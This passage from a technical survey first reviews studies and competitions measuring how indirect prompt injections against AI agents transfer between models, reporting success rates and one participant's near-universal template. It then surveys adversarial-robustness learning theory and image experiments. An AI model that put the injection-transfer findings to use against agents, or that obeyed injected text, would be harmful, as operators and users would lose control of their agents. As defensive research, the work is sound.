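Korgul and colleagues emphasize that attacks transfer unevenly between models. Injections that broke GPT-5 worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that broke DeepSeek-R1. But the asymmetry between any two models follows from the difference in how many injections broke each one. In this case, 80 injections broke GPT-5, 273 broke DeepSeek-R1, and 71 broke both. Those 71 are 88.8% of the injections that broke GPT-5 but only 26.0% of those that broke DeepSeek-R1. Even if all 80 injections that broke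 GPT-5 had also broken DeepSeek-R1, the 26.0% would have risen to just 29%.

The size of the overlap shows that the models tended to fail in the same cases. If the two models had failed independently, about 35 injections would have broken both, but 71 did. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, chance would give about 16, and the actual number was 72. This is roughly what we would expect if injections differed mainly in strength and models mainly in resistance, though the overlap is not complete.

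Some of this transfer comes from the tasks rather than the injected text. Of the 80 injections that succeeded against GPT-5, 77 used buttons, which worked much better than links on every model. If half of the combinations used buttons, about 36% of those succeeded against Claude. Buttons therefore explain part of the rise from 20% to 90%, and some tasks may have been easier to attack on every model.

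*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants developed attacks against particular models. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The organizers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

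Rates of 44% to 81% may be close to the maximum possible, because successful attacks often failed when the organizers repeated them on the same model. But the rates may also be too high, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another. In addition, Opus failed in only 13 of 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and those may have been the easiest to attack on every model.

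Dziemian and colleagues also found 63 nearly identical successful submissions, all from one participant, that together covered 21 of 41 scenarios and nine models. This shows that one idea can work across very different tasks and models, but it doesn't show how often the idea works, because the analysis left out failed attempts. The 63 submissions can also cover at most a third of the 189 possible pairings of those scenarios and models. Because the submissions differed slightly, they were not a universal attack in the strict sense.

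*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports results from an earlier competition with 22 models. One similar template, with only the request changed, worked in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Gemini models and in 33% on Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. There, too, attacks that broke robust models transferred best.

The bound for surrogates does not account for this pattern because it treats all surrogates as interchangeable draws. In the competitions, it mattered a great deal which model an attack had broken. An attack that breaks one robust model may be more likely to transfer than one that breaks several weak models, but it is also harder to find.

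In the earlier competition, models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. Two such models therefore count as fewer than two independent surrogates, but either may be a good surrogate for a third model from that developer. These shared weaknesses may not last from one model generation to the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, these worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had not been part of the competition, so no participant could have adapted an attack to it.

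## Why robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning

The defender also has to generalize, and the amount of data this takes depends on the distribution of the inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated the amount for a distribution simple enough to work out by hand. One training example is enough for high ordinary accuracy on this distribution, but high robust accuracy can take many more.

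### The two-Gaussian model

Every input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Inputs of class +1 are centred at θ and those of class −1 at −θ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, so θ has length √d. The attacker may change each coordinate of an input by at most ε.

The defender doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from n examples. The natural method is to flip the signs of the examples from class −1, so that all of them scatter around θ, and to average the results into a vector w. The classifier then computes a score for each new input x,

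score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

and answers +1 if the score is positive.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example gives this classifier an ordinary error of at most 1%, with high probability, as long as σ is no larger than a constant times d^(1/4). One example is also enough for a robust error of 1% if ε is below about d^(−1/4)/4. For larger ε, up to 1/4, the classifier needs on the order of ε²√d examples. Their main theorem shows that any other learning algorithm needs almost as many. When σ is of order d^(1/4), any algorithm with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has an average robust error of almost 1/2. A model that always answers +1 does about as well, since no attack can change its answer and it is right half the time.

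The √d comes from how estimation errors add up. Each coordinate of w is off by about σ/√n, in a random direction. On an ordinary input these errors mostly cancel, so their total grows only like √d, while the useful part of the score grows like d. An attacker who knows w can choose the direction of every change so that all the errors push the score toward the wrong answer, and their total then also grows like d. Per coordinate, the attacker gains about 0.8·ε·σ/√n from the errors, and the useful part contributes about 1. The defender therefore needs n to exceed roughly 0.64·ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d when σ = d^(1/4).

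### A lower bound that rests on a universal attack

The proof of the main theorem uses a single pair of perturbations to cover every possible algorithm.

1. Draw θ at random from a standard normal distribution, and give the defender n examples. If the defender's error is high on average over θ, it must be high for at least some θ.
2. The examples do not determine θ. Given the examples, θ follows a normal distribution around m = n/(σ² + n) · z̄, where z̄ is the average of the sign-flipped examples.
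3. For anyone who has seen only the examples, a new input from class +1 is therefore normally distributed around m, and a new input from class −1 around −m, with the same spread.
4. The attacker subtracts m from every input of class +1 and adds m to every input of class −1. Both classes are now normally distributed around zero, and no classifier can tell them apart. Whatever the defender learned from the examples, its average error is 1/2.
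5. The attacker may do this only if no coordinate of m exceeds ε. Before the examples are known, each coordinate of m is normal with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)).

Together these steps give

expected robust error ≥ ½ · P( √(n/(σ² + n)) · max|vᵢ| ≤ ε ),

where v₁, …, v_d are independent standard normal numbers. The largest of d such numbers grows like √(2 ln d), which is where the logarithm in the theorem comes from.

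The fourth step is the most important because the attacker computes m from the defender's training examples, without needing the new input or the learning algorithm. The same perturbation works on every new input of a class and, on average over the possible values of θ, against every classifier that could be learned from those examples. The lower bound on robust learning is therefore also a theorem about universal attacks, specifically those with one perturbation per class, like the SNLI words of Wallace and colleagues.

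Schmidt and colleagues point out that the bound also holds without an attacker who reacts to individual inputs, such as when the centres of the two classes move by m between training and use.

### A worked example

Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 6. The defender has one example, so each coordinate of w equals the correct value plus an error with standard deviation 6.

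**Ordinary accuracy.** For a new input of class +1, the score averages about 10,000, because each coordinate contributes 1 on average. Noise in the input gives the score a standard deviation of 6 times the length of w. The length is about √(10,000 · (1 + 36)) = 608, so the standard deviation is about 3,650. The mean is 2.74 standard deviations above zero, which gives an accuracy of 99.7%.

An attacker who has the classifier's parameters w needs no data to find the most damaging change to an input. At ε = 0.5, that change moves every coordinate of a class +1 input by 0.5 in the direction opposite to the sign of the corresponding coordinate of w. This lowers the score by half the sum of the absolute values in w. Each coordinate of w is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 6, so its absolute value averages 4.85 and the score falls by about 24,300. The mean score is then −14,300,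 which is 3.9 standard deviations below zero, and the classifier is right on about one input in 20,000.

**An attacker who knows the task but not the classifier.** This attacker knows θ exactly, perhaps from millions of examples, but knows nothing about the errors in w. The best fixed change is to subtract 0.5·θ, which moves inputs halfway from their class centre to the midpoint between the classes. This lowers the score by only 5,000, so its mean is still 1.37 spreads above zero and the classifier is still right on 91% of inputs.

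The table also includes two weaker attackers. One chooses the direction of each change at random. The other trains a surrogate classifier on one example of its own and uses the attack that works best against that surrogate.

| What the attacker knows | Change in mean score | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 99.7% |
| Nothing (random directions) | about ±300 | 99.7% |
| A surrogate trained on a different example | about −660 | over 99% |
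| The task, perfectly | −5,000 | 91% |
| The classifier's parameters, with no data | −24,300 | below 0.01% |

If w had no errors, the attacker with the parameters could lower the score by only 5,000, the same as the attacker who knows the task. The other 19,300 points come from errors in the defender's estimate, so an attacker in this model mainly needs to know those errors. It cannot learn them from any amount of its own data, but it can learn them completely from the defender's training example, because a surrogate trained on that example would be an exact copy of the classifier. A surrogate trained on a different example is almost useless.

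For a linear classifier like this one, the most damaging perturbation depends only on the label, so an attacker who tailors perturbations to each input can do no better than one who uses a single perturbation per class. Using the same perturbation for both classes shifts every score in the same direction, so the classifier gets nearly all inputs of one class wrong and nearly all inputs of the other right. Universal risk is therefore about 50%, while robust error is close to 100%.

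More examples shrink the defender's errors. With n examples, each coordinate of w has an error with standard deviation 6/√n.

| Defender's examples | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy against an attacker with the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | below 0.01% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 52% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 99% |

With 15 examples, the errors have a standard deviation of 1.55 and the absolute values in w average 1.485. The attack lowers the mean score by about 7,430, to 2,570. The spread has shrunk to 1,106 because w is shorter, so the mean is 2.3 times the spread and the robust accuracy is 99%.

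These figures are for the averaging classifier. At this noise level, the formula for all algorithms gives a lower bound on robust error of almost zero, because it requires every coordinate of m to be within the limit of 0.5, and with one example about two dozen of the 10,000 coordinates exceed it. An attacker could trim those few and still reduce the averaging classifier's accuracy to about 50%, so the formula understates what an attacker can do. The bound is more informative when there is more noise. At σ = 10, one example still gives about 84% ordinary accuracy, but no algorithm can have an average robust accuracy above 50.3%.

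### The Bernoulli model, where thresholding removes the cost

Robust learning does not always need more data. Schmidt and colleagues give a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1, like a pixel that is either white or black. The two classes have opposite typical patterns, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. When τ is at least of order d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%.

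Linear classifiers are as vulnerable here as in the Gaussian model. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.083, each coordinate matches its class 58.3% of the time. A linear classifier trained on one example has a mean score of about 276 with a spread of 100, and is 99.7% accurate. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower the score by 5,000. More data would not make this classifier robust, because its mean score would be only 1,660 even if its weights matched the pattern exactly.

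The defender can instead round every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before computing the score. If an attacker changes a 1 to 0.5, rounding changes it back to 1. For any ε below 1, rounding restores the original input exactly, so the robust accuracy from the same single example is still 99.7%.

Rounding works because the defender knows, independently of the examples, that the inputs take only two values. In the Gaussian model such a step cannot help much, because the lower bound covers every algorithm. Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits. Adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images their network needed to reach a given robust accuracy. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs.

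### A model where the cost is exponential

The gap can also be much larger than √d. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a family of tasks in which all but one of the coordinates are random signs. A fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of signs, so knowing the labels of some combinations gives no information about the others. The last coordinate reveals the label directly, but its size is only a tiny δ.

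An ordinary learner reads the last coordinate and is always right. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a change of size δ, and the defender must then rely on the arbitrary rule. A perfectly robust classifier exists, because small changes cannot flip the large coordinates, but the defender can learn it only by seeing nearly every combination of them. With 23 coordinates there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, so no algorithm can have an average robust accuracy above 51%.

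This proof also uses one fixed change per class, subtracting δ from the last coordinate in one class and adding it in the other. But here the attacker needs neither the defender's parameters nor its training data. It is enough to know which coordinate carries the fragile clue. The importance of the defender's estimation errors is therefore a feature of the Gaussian model, and in other tasks knowledge of the task alone can be enough. (Guarantees that hold for every distribution are a different problem and need measures of richness such as the VC dimension.)

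Prach and Lampert looked for fragile clues of this kind in CIFAR-10. Of the 3,072 directions in which the images can vary, they removed the 512 with the most variation, which left only 2% of the total. A standard network trained on the remainder still classified 85% of test images correctly, but a network trained to be robust gave guaranteed answers on only 9%. With all the directions, the figures were 94% and 62%. Directions with little variation thus carry a lot of information that only ordinary learning can use. This makes the robust task harder on real images too, though much less so than in the constructed example.

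### Measured gaps on images

The standard way to make a network robust is adversarial training, in which the defender repeatedly attacks the current model and trains it on the altered images. When Schmidt and colleagues did this on MNIST, robust accuracy (100% minus robust error) reached about 90% on test images, close to the accuracy on training images. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, a robust generalization gap of about 50 percentage points. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so mistakes on unaltered images account for only about 13 of the 53 points of robust error.

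They also trained networks on subsets of different sizes. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped rising well before robust accuracy did. They concluded that CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, might be too small to train a standard network robustly.

Prach and Lampert repeated this kind of experiment with networks that come with a robustness guarantee. They measured certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a calculation proves that no allowed perturbation changes a correct answer. A network's robust accuracy is at least this share and at most the accuracy measured by testing with attacks. On subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training images raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Longer training on the same images helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

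Prach and Lampert also ruled out two other explanations: that the networks are too limited to fit the data robustly, and that robust architectures generalize badly in general. On the first, one network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even for perturbations about seven times the usual size. On the second, a single architecture reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending only on the loss function used to train it. The networks could not both fit the training images robustly and carry that robustness over to new images.

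### Robust overfitting

The gap depends on training length and perturbation size as well as the number of images. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 108 and then declined, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. This is robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020. It was severe for perturbations of up to 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale and mild for those of up to 2.

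The training images stay the same during training, so a bound that depends only on their number and the richness of the model class cannot explain why the gap widens. The defender can avoid some of the damage by holding back some images and stopping training when robust accuracy on them peaks.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the network first learns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and later abandons them. A wheel helps rule out a frog, but it also raises the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, which training penalizes. They found that the features behind different classes were more similar at the most robust checkpoint than at the end of training. Training on softer labels, which give some credit to similar classes, also reduced the decline in robustness. These findings fit their account, but they don't show that losing the shared features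 causes the decline, because the network also memorizes its training images in the same period.

A model can fit its training images under attack and still be robust on new ones. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified transformer on artificial images in which one patch carries the class signal and the others contain only noise. If the signal is strong enough for the number of examples, and the perturbations are small compared with the signal, adversarial training brings the robust loss on the training images close to zero while the robust error on new images stays small. The signal patch is identical in every image of a class, which makes the task much easier than recognizing real objects.

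Noise in the labels has the opposite effect. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove that a smooth model must have a robust generalization gap if it fits noisy labels more closely than the noise allows on new data. For squared error, the gap is at least

noise variance − (√(training error) + L·ε)²,

where L limits how fast the model's output can change and ε is here the length of the perturbation. With a noise variance of 0.25, a training error of 0.01 and L·ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. But the bound is largest when ε is zero, so it describes a gap that exists without any attacker and gives no reason for robust learning to need extra data.

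### Synthetic images and scaling laws

Since 2018, defenders have made most of their progress on CIFAR-10 by adding synthetic images to their training data. These images come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The table shows accuracy on test images when each pixel value may change by up to 8 out of 255. The robust figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compiles the results up to 50 million images, and the last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The two numbers after WideResNet, a family of image networks, give the network's depth and width.

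| Synthetic images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer, method of Huang and colleagues | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

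The later networks are larger and most of them trained for longer, so the gain doesn't come from data alone. The two rows for WideResNet-28-10 give the closest comparison. Training on twenty times as many images, for three times as many epochs, added 3.3 percentage points, or about 0.8 per doubling of the number of images. That is much less than the 5 points per doubling that Prach and Lampert found on real images, although they measured certified accuracy against a different kind of perturbation.

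Huang and colleagues added 4 million synthetic images to the ImageNet training data for two networks, keeping the architectures fixed. Robust accuracy against changes of up to 4 out of 255 in pixel values rose from 49.4% to 54.3% on one network and from 51.6% to 54.9% on the other.

The success of synthetic images is evidence against the idea that CIFAR-10 had too few images. The diffusion models that generated up to 50 million images for these results were trained only on CIFAR-10. In the Gaussian model, generating synthetic examples from the sample would not get around the lower bound, because the bound holds for every algorithm, including one that trains a generator on the sample and then a classifier on the generator's output. Yet on CIFAR-10 this approach raised robust accuracy from 55% to about 70%. The original 50,000 images evidently contained more information about robust classification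 than earlier training methods had used. The generator's design may also supply useful assumptions about what images look like, much as rounding does in the Bernoulli model. Schmidt and colleagues had named such prior knowledge as a possible way around their bound.

A model can have a small robust generalization gap and still not be robust. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a method that, with 50,000 synthetic images, reduced the gap on CIFAR-100 from 14.3 points to 2.5. Robust accuracy on test images rose from 31.0% to only 36.2%. If the gap was measured with a similar attack, the network also fails on about 60% of its training images. The problem is then fitting the training data, and a larger network may help more than additional images.

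More data also improves robustness without adversarial training, but slowly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks included geometric masks, corrupted images and changes of artistic style, and none used the model's parameters. Each tenfold increase in training images was associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points in average attack success, and the fitted line falls from 36% to 23% over the whole range. This trend may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more images also tended to be larger. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of those used for its closest rivals.

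Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scaling could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with formulas such as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, their fit puts the limit at about 90% robust accuracy. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate as 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The prediction extends the curve far beyond the experiments, and a better training method would change it.

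Results since then are still well below that limit. *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 survey by Bunzel, compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The best had a robust accuracy of 75.3%, and the newest entries date from 2024. The transformer that Huang and colleagues trained in 2026 reached 72.0%. Bunzel also found that robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than standard models with the same or a similar architecture.

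Part of the remaining robust error may come from the test and not the models. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. Many no longer clearly showed the labeled object, and some seemed to show a different one. Assuming people would classify all the other altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit. The study was small. Its attacks also targeted the network, so images designed to fool people could lower the human figure. After the researchers removed 727 images they judged invalid, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate rose to 96.5%. Unclear images therefore explain some of the network's error, but it still trails the human estimate by 17 points.

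## Worst-case bounds on learning a robust classifier

The Gaussian model and the image experiments each concern one source of data. A defender who doesn't know the source needs a number of examples that is enough for every source. For ordinary learning, that number grows in proportion to the VC dimension of the class of classifiers. The best bounds for robust learning were far larger until two proofs in August and September 2026 brought them down to the ordinary rate.

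Here d is the VC dimension of the class, not the number of coordinates as in the Gaussian model. As before, ε and δ are the error and failure probability in the PAC standard. Every classifier outputs +1 or −1. In the realizable case, some classifier in the class has zero robust error. In the agnostic case, there may be no such classifier, so the defender aims for a robust error within ε of the lowest in the class.

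### When each input has k perturbations

The simplest attacker chooses among k altered versions of each input. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, treat this as a game. The attacker spreads weight over the altered versions of each training input, and the defender finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. The attacker then shifts weight to the versions that this classifier gets wrong, and the two repeat the process many times. The defender finally answers with a classifier picked at random from all those it found. This takes on the order of

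(d · k · log k + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples. For the 20-token suffixes of earlier sections, k is about 10⁹⁰, so a bound proportional to k is useless.

A later bound replaces k · log k with log k. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) credits it to a 2022 paper by the same three researchers. The logarithm comes from counting labellings. Together, n inputs have nk altered versions, and by the earlier limit on sortings, a class of VC dimension d can label these versions in at most (enk/d)^d ways. The labels determine which of the n inputs the attacker can break. For every pattern of broken and unbroken inputs to be possible, the class needs at least 2ⁿ labellings, so n cannot be much larger than d · log₂ k. For the suffixes, this limit is about 309d.

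A defender who minimizes robust error on the training data therefore needs roughly 300 times as much data as the ordinary bound requires. That increase is modest, given that the classifier must resist 10⁹⁰ alterations of every input. But if the attacker can change pixel values continuously, the number of alterations, k, is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

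A proper learner must output a member of the class. For example, robust empirical risk minimization (robust ERM) returns the member with the lowest robust error on the training data. Adversarial training approximates robust ERM for neural networks. In ordinary learning, minimizing the training error is enough to learn any class of finite VC dimension. But *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that in robust learning every proper learner can fail, even when the VC dimension is 1.

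Their construction for a defender with 100 training examples uses 300 inputs, which all have the correct label +1 and are so far apart that no two share an altered version. For every choice of 100 of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that labels a single altered version of each chosen input −1 and everything else +1. These altered versions are the classifier's weak spots, and no two classifiers share one.

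This class has about 4 × 10⁸¹ members, but its VC dimension is only 1. To label two points in all four ways, the class would need one classifier that labels both points −1 and another that labels the first −1 and the second +1. The first point would then be a weak spot of two classifiers, which the construction rules out.

Now suppose the source draws evenly from 200 of the 300 inputs. The classifier whose weak spots are all at the other 100 has a robust error of zero, but the defender doesn't know which 200 inputs the source uses. The defender can avoid classifiers with weak spots at the training inputs. If the 100 training examples are all different, 200 inputs remain unseen, and the source uses half of them. The chosen classifier has its 100 weak spots among these unseen inputs, so on average it has weak spots at 50 of the source's 200 inputs, an average robust error of 25%. Repeated training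 examples raise this error. The ordinary error is zero because every classifier in the class labels every unaltered input correctly.

The same construction works for any number of training examples, using three times as many inputs as examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro combined these cases into a single class whose VC dimension is still at most 1. For any sample size and any proper learner for this class, there is a source on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

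An improper learner, which may output a classifier outside the class, can solve the example easily. No two classifiers in the class share a weak spot, so a majority vote of any three different ones answers +1 everywhere and has zero robust error. The vote is outside the class because every member has 100 weak spots.

The class is artificial, but the failure can also occur with familiar classifiers. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin. The proof uses artificial perturbation sets, each made of many patches scattered over a sphere. If the attacker can move each input by any step up to a fixed length, robust ERM learns linear classifiers with about as many examples as ordinary learning needs. Montasser and colleagues (2019) left open whether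 proper learning also fails for the networks people actually use.

### From an exponential bound to tolerance

The 2019 paper also gave an improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. It uses boosting, which trains classifiers one after another and gives more weight to whatever the earlier ones got wrong. Each classifier comes from robust ERM on a small subset of the data, and the weights are on altered versions of the training inputs. The final majority vote is right on every altered version of every training input. A small number of training examples determines this vote, so the rest serve as a test of it, much as held-out tasks do for an attacker.

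Ignoring logarithmic factors, this learner needs d · d*/ε examples in the realizable case. Here d* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers for which every combination of answers occurs on some input. For linear classifiers d* is about the same as d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10 and about 2.1 million for d = 20.

Researchers then relaxed the goal. In learning with tolerance, the defender must resist perturbations up to some size r, but is compared only with the best classifier for perturbations up to the slightly larger size (1 + γ)r. Ashtiani and colleagues found a simple learner that runs robust ERM with the larger perturbations, then removes isolated weak spots by giving each new input the majority label in a small ball around it.

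The number of examples this takes grows linearly with d, up to logarithmic factors, and also grows with the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, and a tolerance of 10%, the bound is about 7,400 times d/ε, ignoring constants. Smoothing takes the final classifier slightly outside the class. Some step of this kind is unavoidable, because Ashtiani and colleagues prove that proper learning, which must return a classifier from the class, can fail even with tolerance.

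### Bagging

The 2019 paper had suggested bagging as an alternative to minimizing robust error directly. Bagging, a method from the 1990s, trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that this works. With n training examples, the algorithm is as follows.

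1. Pick a random number t between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t examples in the data.
3. Run robust ERM on this resample.
4. Repeat the first three steps on the order of d* + log(1/δ) times, and let the resulting classifiers vote.

In the realizable case, the robust error of the vote is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples needed is therefore linear in d for every perturbation set.

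The reason lies in the order of a maximum and an average. Imagine that the defender could draw many separate training sets S and run robust ERM on each. For a new input, consider two quantities:

A = the average over S of [ the maximum over altered versions z of (1 if the classifier from S is wrong at z, otherwise 0) ]

B = the maximum over z of [ the average over S of (1 if the classifier from S is wrong at z, otherwise 0) ]

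A is the chance that an attacker who sees a single classifier before choosing z can break it. B is the largest share of classifiers that any one z can fool. B never exceeds A, for the same reason that universal risk never exceeds robust error, with training sets in place of inputs. In the class with 300 inputs, A stays large because each classifier has weak spots, but B can be tiny because those weak spots differ between classifiers.

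Montasser shows that B, averaged over new inputs, always becomes small as the training sets grow. Suppose a rule fixed in advance replaces each input with one altered version. Learning to classify the replaced inputs is then an ordinary problem, and its VC dimension is still at most d. Robust ERM is right on every altered version of its training inputs, including the replaced ones, so by ordinary learning theory its average error is small. This holds for every fixed rule, including the one that picks the z fooling the largest share of classifiers, which counts as fixed because it depends on the average over training sets and not on any one of them. The argument fails for A because there the attacker tailors the rule to the errors of one classifier, as the attacker who knew the parameters did in the Gaussian model.

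A majority vote is wrong at z only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong at z. The vote's robust error is therefore at most twice the average of B. A real defender has only one training set, so the resamples take the place of separate training sets.

### Binomial-bagging and its proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reached the same realizable rate a month later in independent work, with a variant they call binomial-bagging. The defender keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2 and runs robust ERM on the examples kept. In the exact version, the defender runs robust ERM on all 2^m subsets of the m examples and combines the resulting classifiers by vote.

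The proof starts with m examples on which some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Remove one example, build the vote from the others, and test whether any altered version of the removed example fools the vote. Repeat this for every example, and let q be the number of removed examples with an altered version that fools the vote. For each of these q examples, choose one such version.

1. When a test fails, at least half of the subsets that omit the removed example gave a classifier that was wrong at the fixed version. Those subsets make up at least a quarter of all subsets.
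2. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong at no fewer than q/4 of the q fixed versions. This is possible only if at least one subset in 16 gives a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of them.
3. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q points. So some single pattern, with at least q/5 wrong answers, comes from at least a share 1/(16 · (eq/d)^d) of all subsets.
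4. A classifier is never wrong at an altered version of an example in its own subset. A subset can therefore produce this pattern only if it omits all of the q/5 or more examples in question, and the share of subsets that do so is at most 2^(−q/5).

Comparing the last two steps gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot be large. Hanneke and Shaeiri calculate that q is at most 60d, however many examples there are. Each test treats the removed example as a new input, so the average robust error of the vote is at most 60d/m.

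Subsampling matters in the fourth step because many of the classifiers could share a weak spot at a training example only if their subsets all omitted that example. A subset omits any given example half the time, but it omits 100 given examples at once only about once in 10³⁰ subsets.

A bound on the average error still allows an occasional bad sample. To get a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri build one vote from each of many initial stretches of the data and take a majority of these votes. The defender then needs on the order of

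d/ε + log(1/δ)/ε

examples in the realizable case. For the agnostic case, they keep the share of classifiers voting for each label and use held-out examples to choose the share at which the answer switches. That takes on the order of

d/ε² + log(1/δ)/ε²

examples. Montasser's agnostic bound is larger by the square of a logarithm of the sample size. Both of Hanneke and Shaeiri's rates are the best possible up to constant factors, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can change nothing, and it already needs this many examples.

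They also prove a sharper agnostic bound. If the best classifier in the class has robust error R, the defender's robust error exceeds R by at most a constant times

√(R · (d + log(1/δ)) / m) + (d + log(1/δ)) / m.

When R is close to zero, the second term dominates and the defender learns almost as quickly as in the realizable case. A large R slows learning, as it does in ordinary learning.

The table compares the realizable bounds with the ordinary rate of d/ε for a class with d = 10. It leaves out constants and minor logarithms.

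| Year | Method | Restriction | Factor over the ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Boosting | None | up to 2,047 |
| 2022 | Robust ERM | At most k perturbations per input | about 300 for 20-token suffixes |
| 2025 | Robust ERM, then smoothing | Tolerance of 10% | about 7,400 for CIFAR-10 images |
| 2026 | Bagging | None | a constant |

### Why this does not contradict the Gaussian model

The √(number of coordinates) gap in the Gaussian model and the constant factor in the 2026 theorems are both correct. The gap is for one easy source, whereas the theorems compare the hardest source for robust learning with the hardest for ordinary learning.

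In the worked Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates, one training example gave 99.7% ordinary accuracy, and 15 gave 99% robust accuracy. Linear classifiers on 10,000 coordinates have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so on the hardest data distribution, even ordinary learning needs on the order of a million examples for an error of 1%. A guarantee of that size is far above both 1 and 15, so it is consistent with ordinary and robust learning needing different numbers of examples.

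The theorems therefore rule out one explanation for the large robust generalization gaps on CIFAR-10, namely that robustness always requires more data in the worst case. They don't establish how much more data it requires on photographs. The guarantee also applies to a vote among classifiers, whereas adversarial training normally returns a single network. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether votes among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting.

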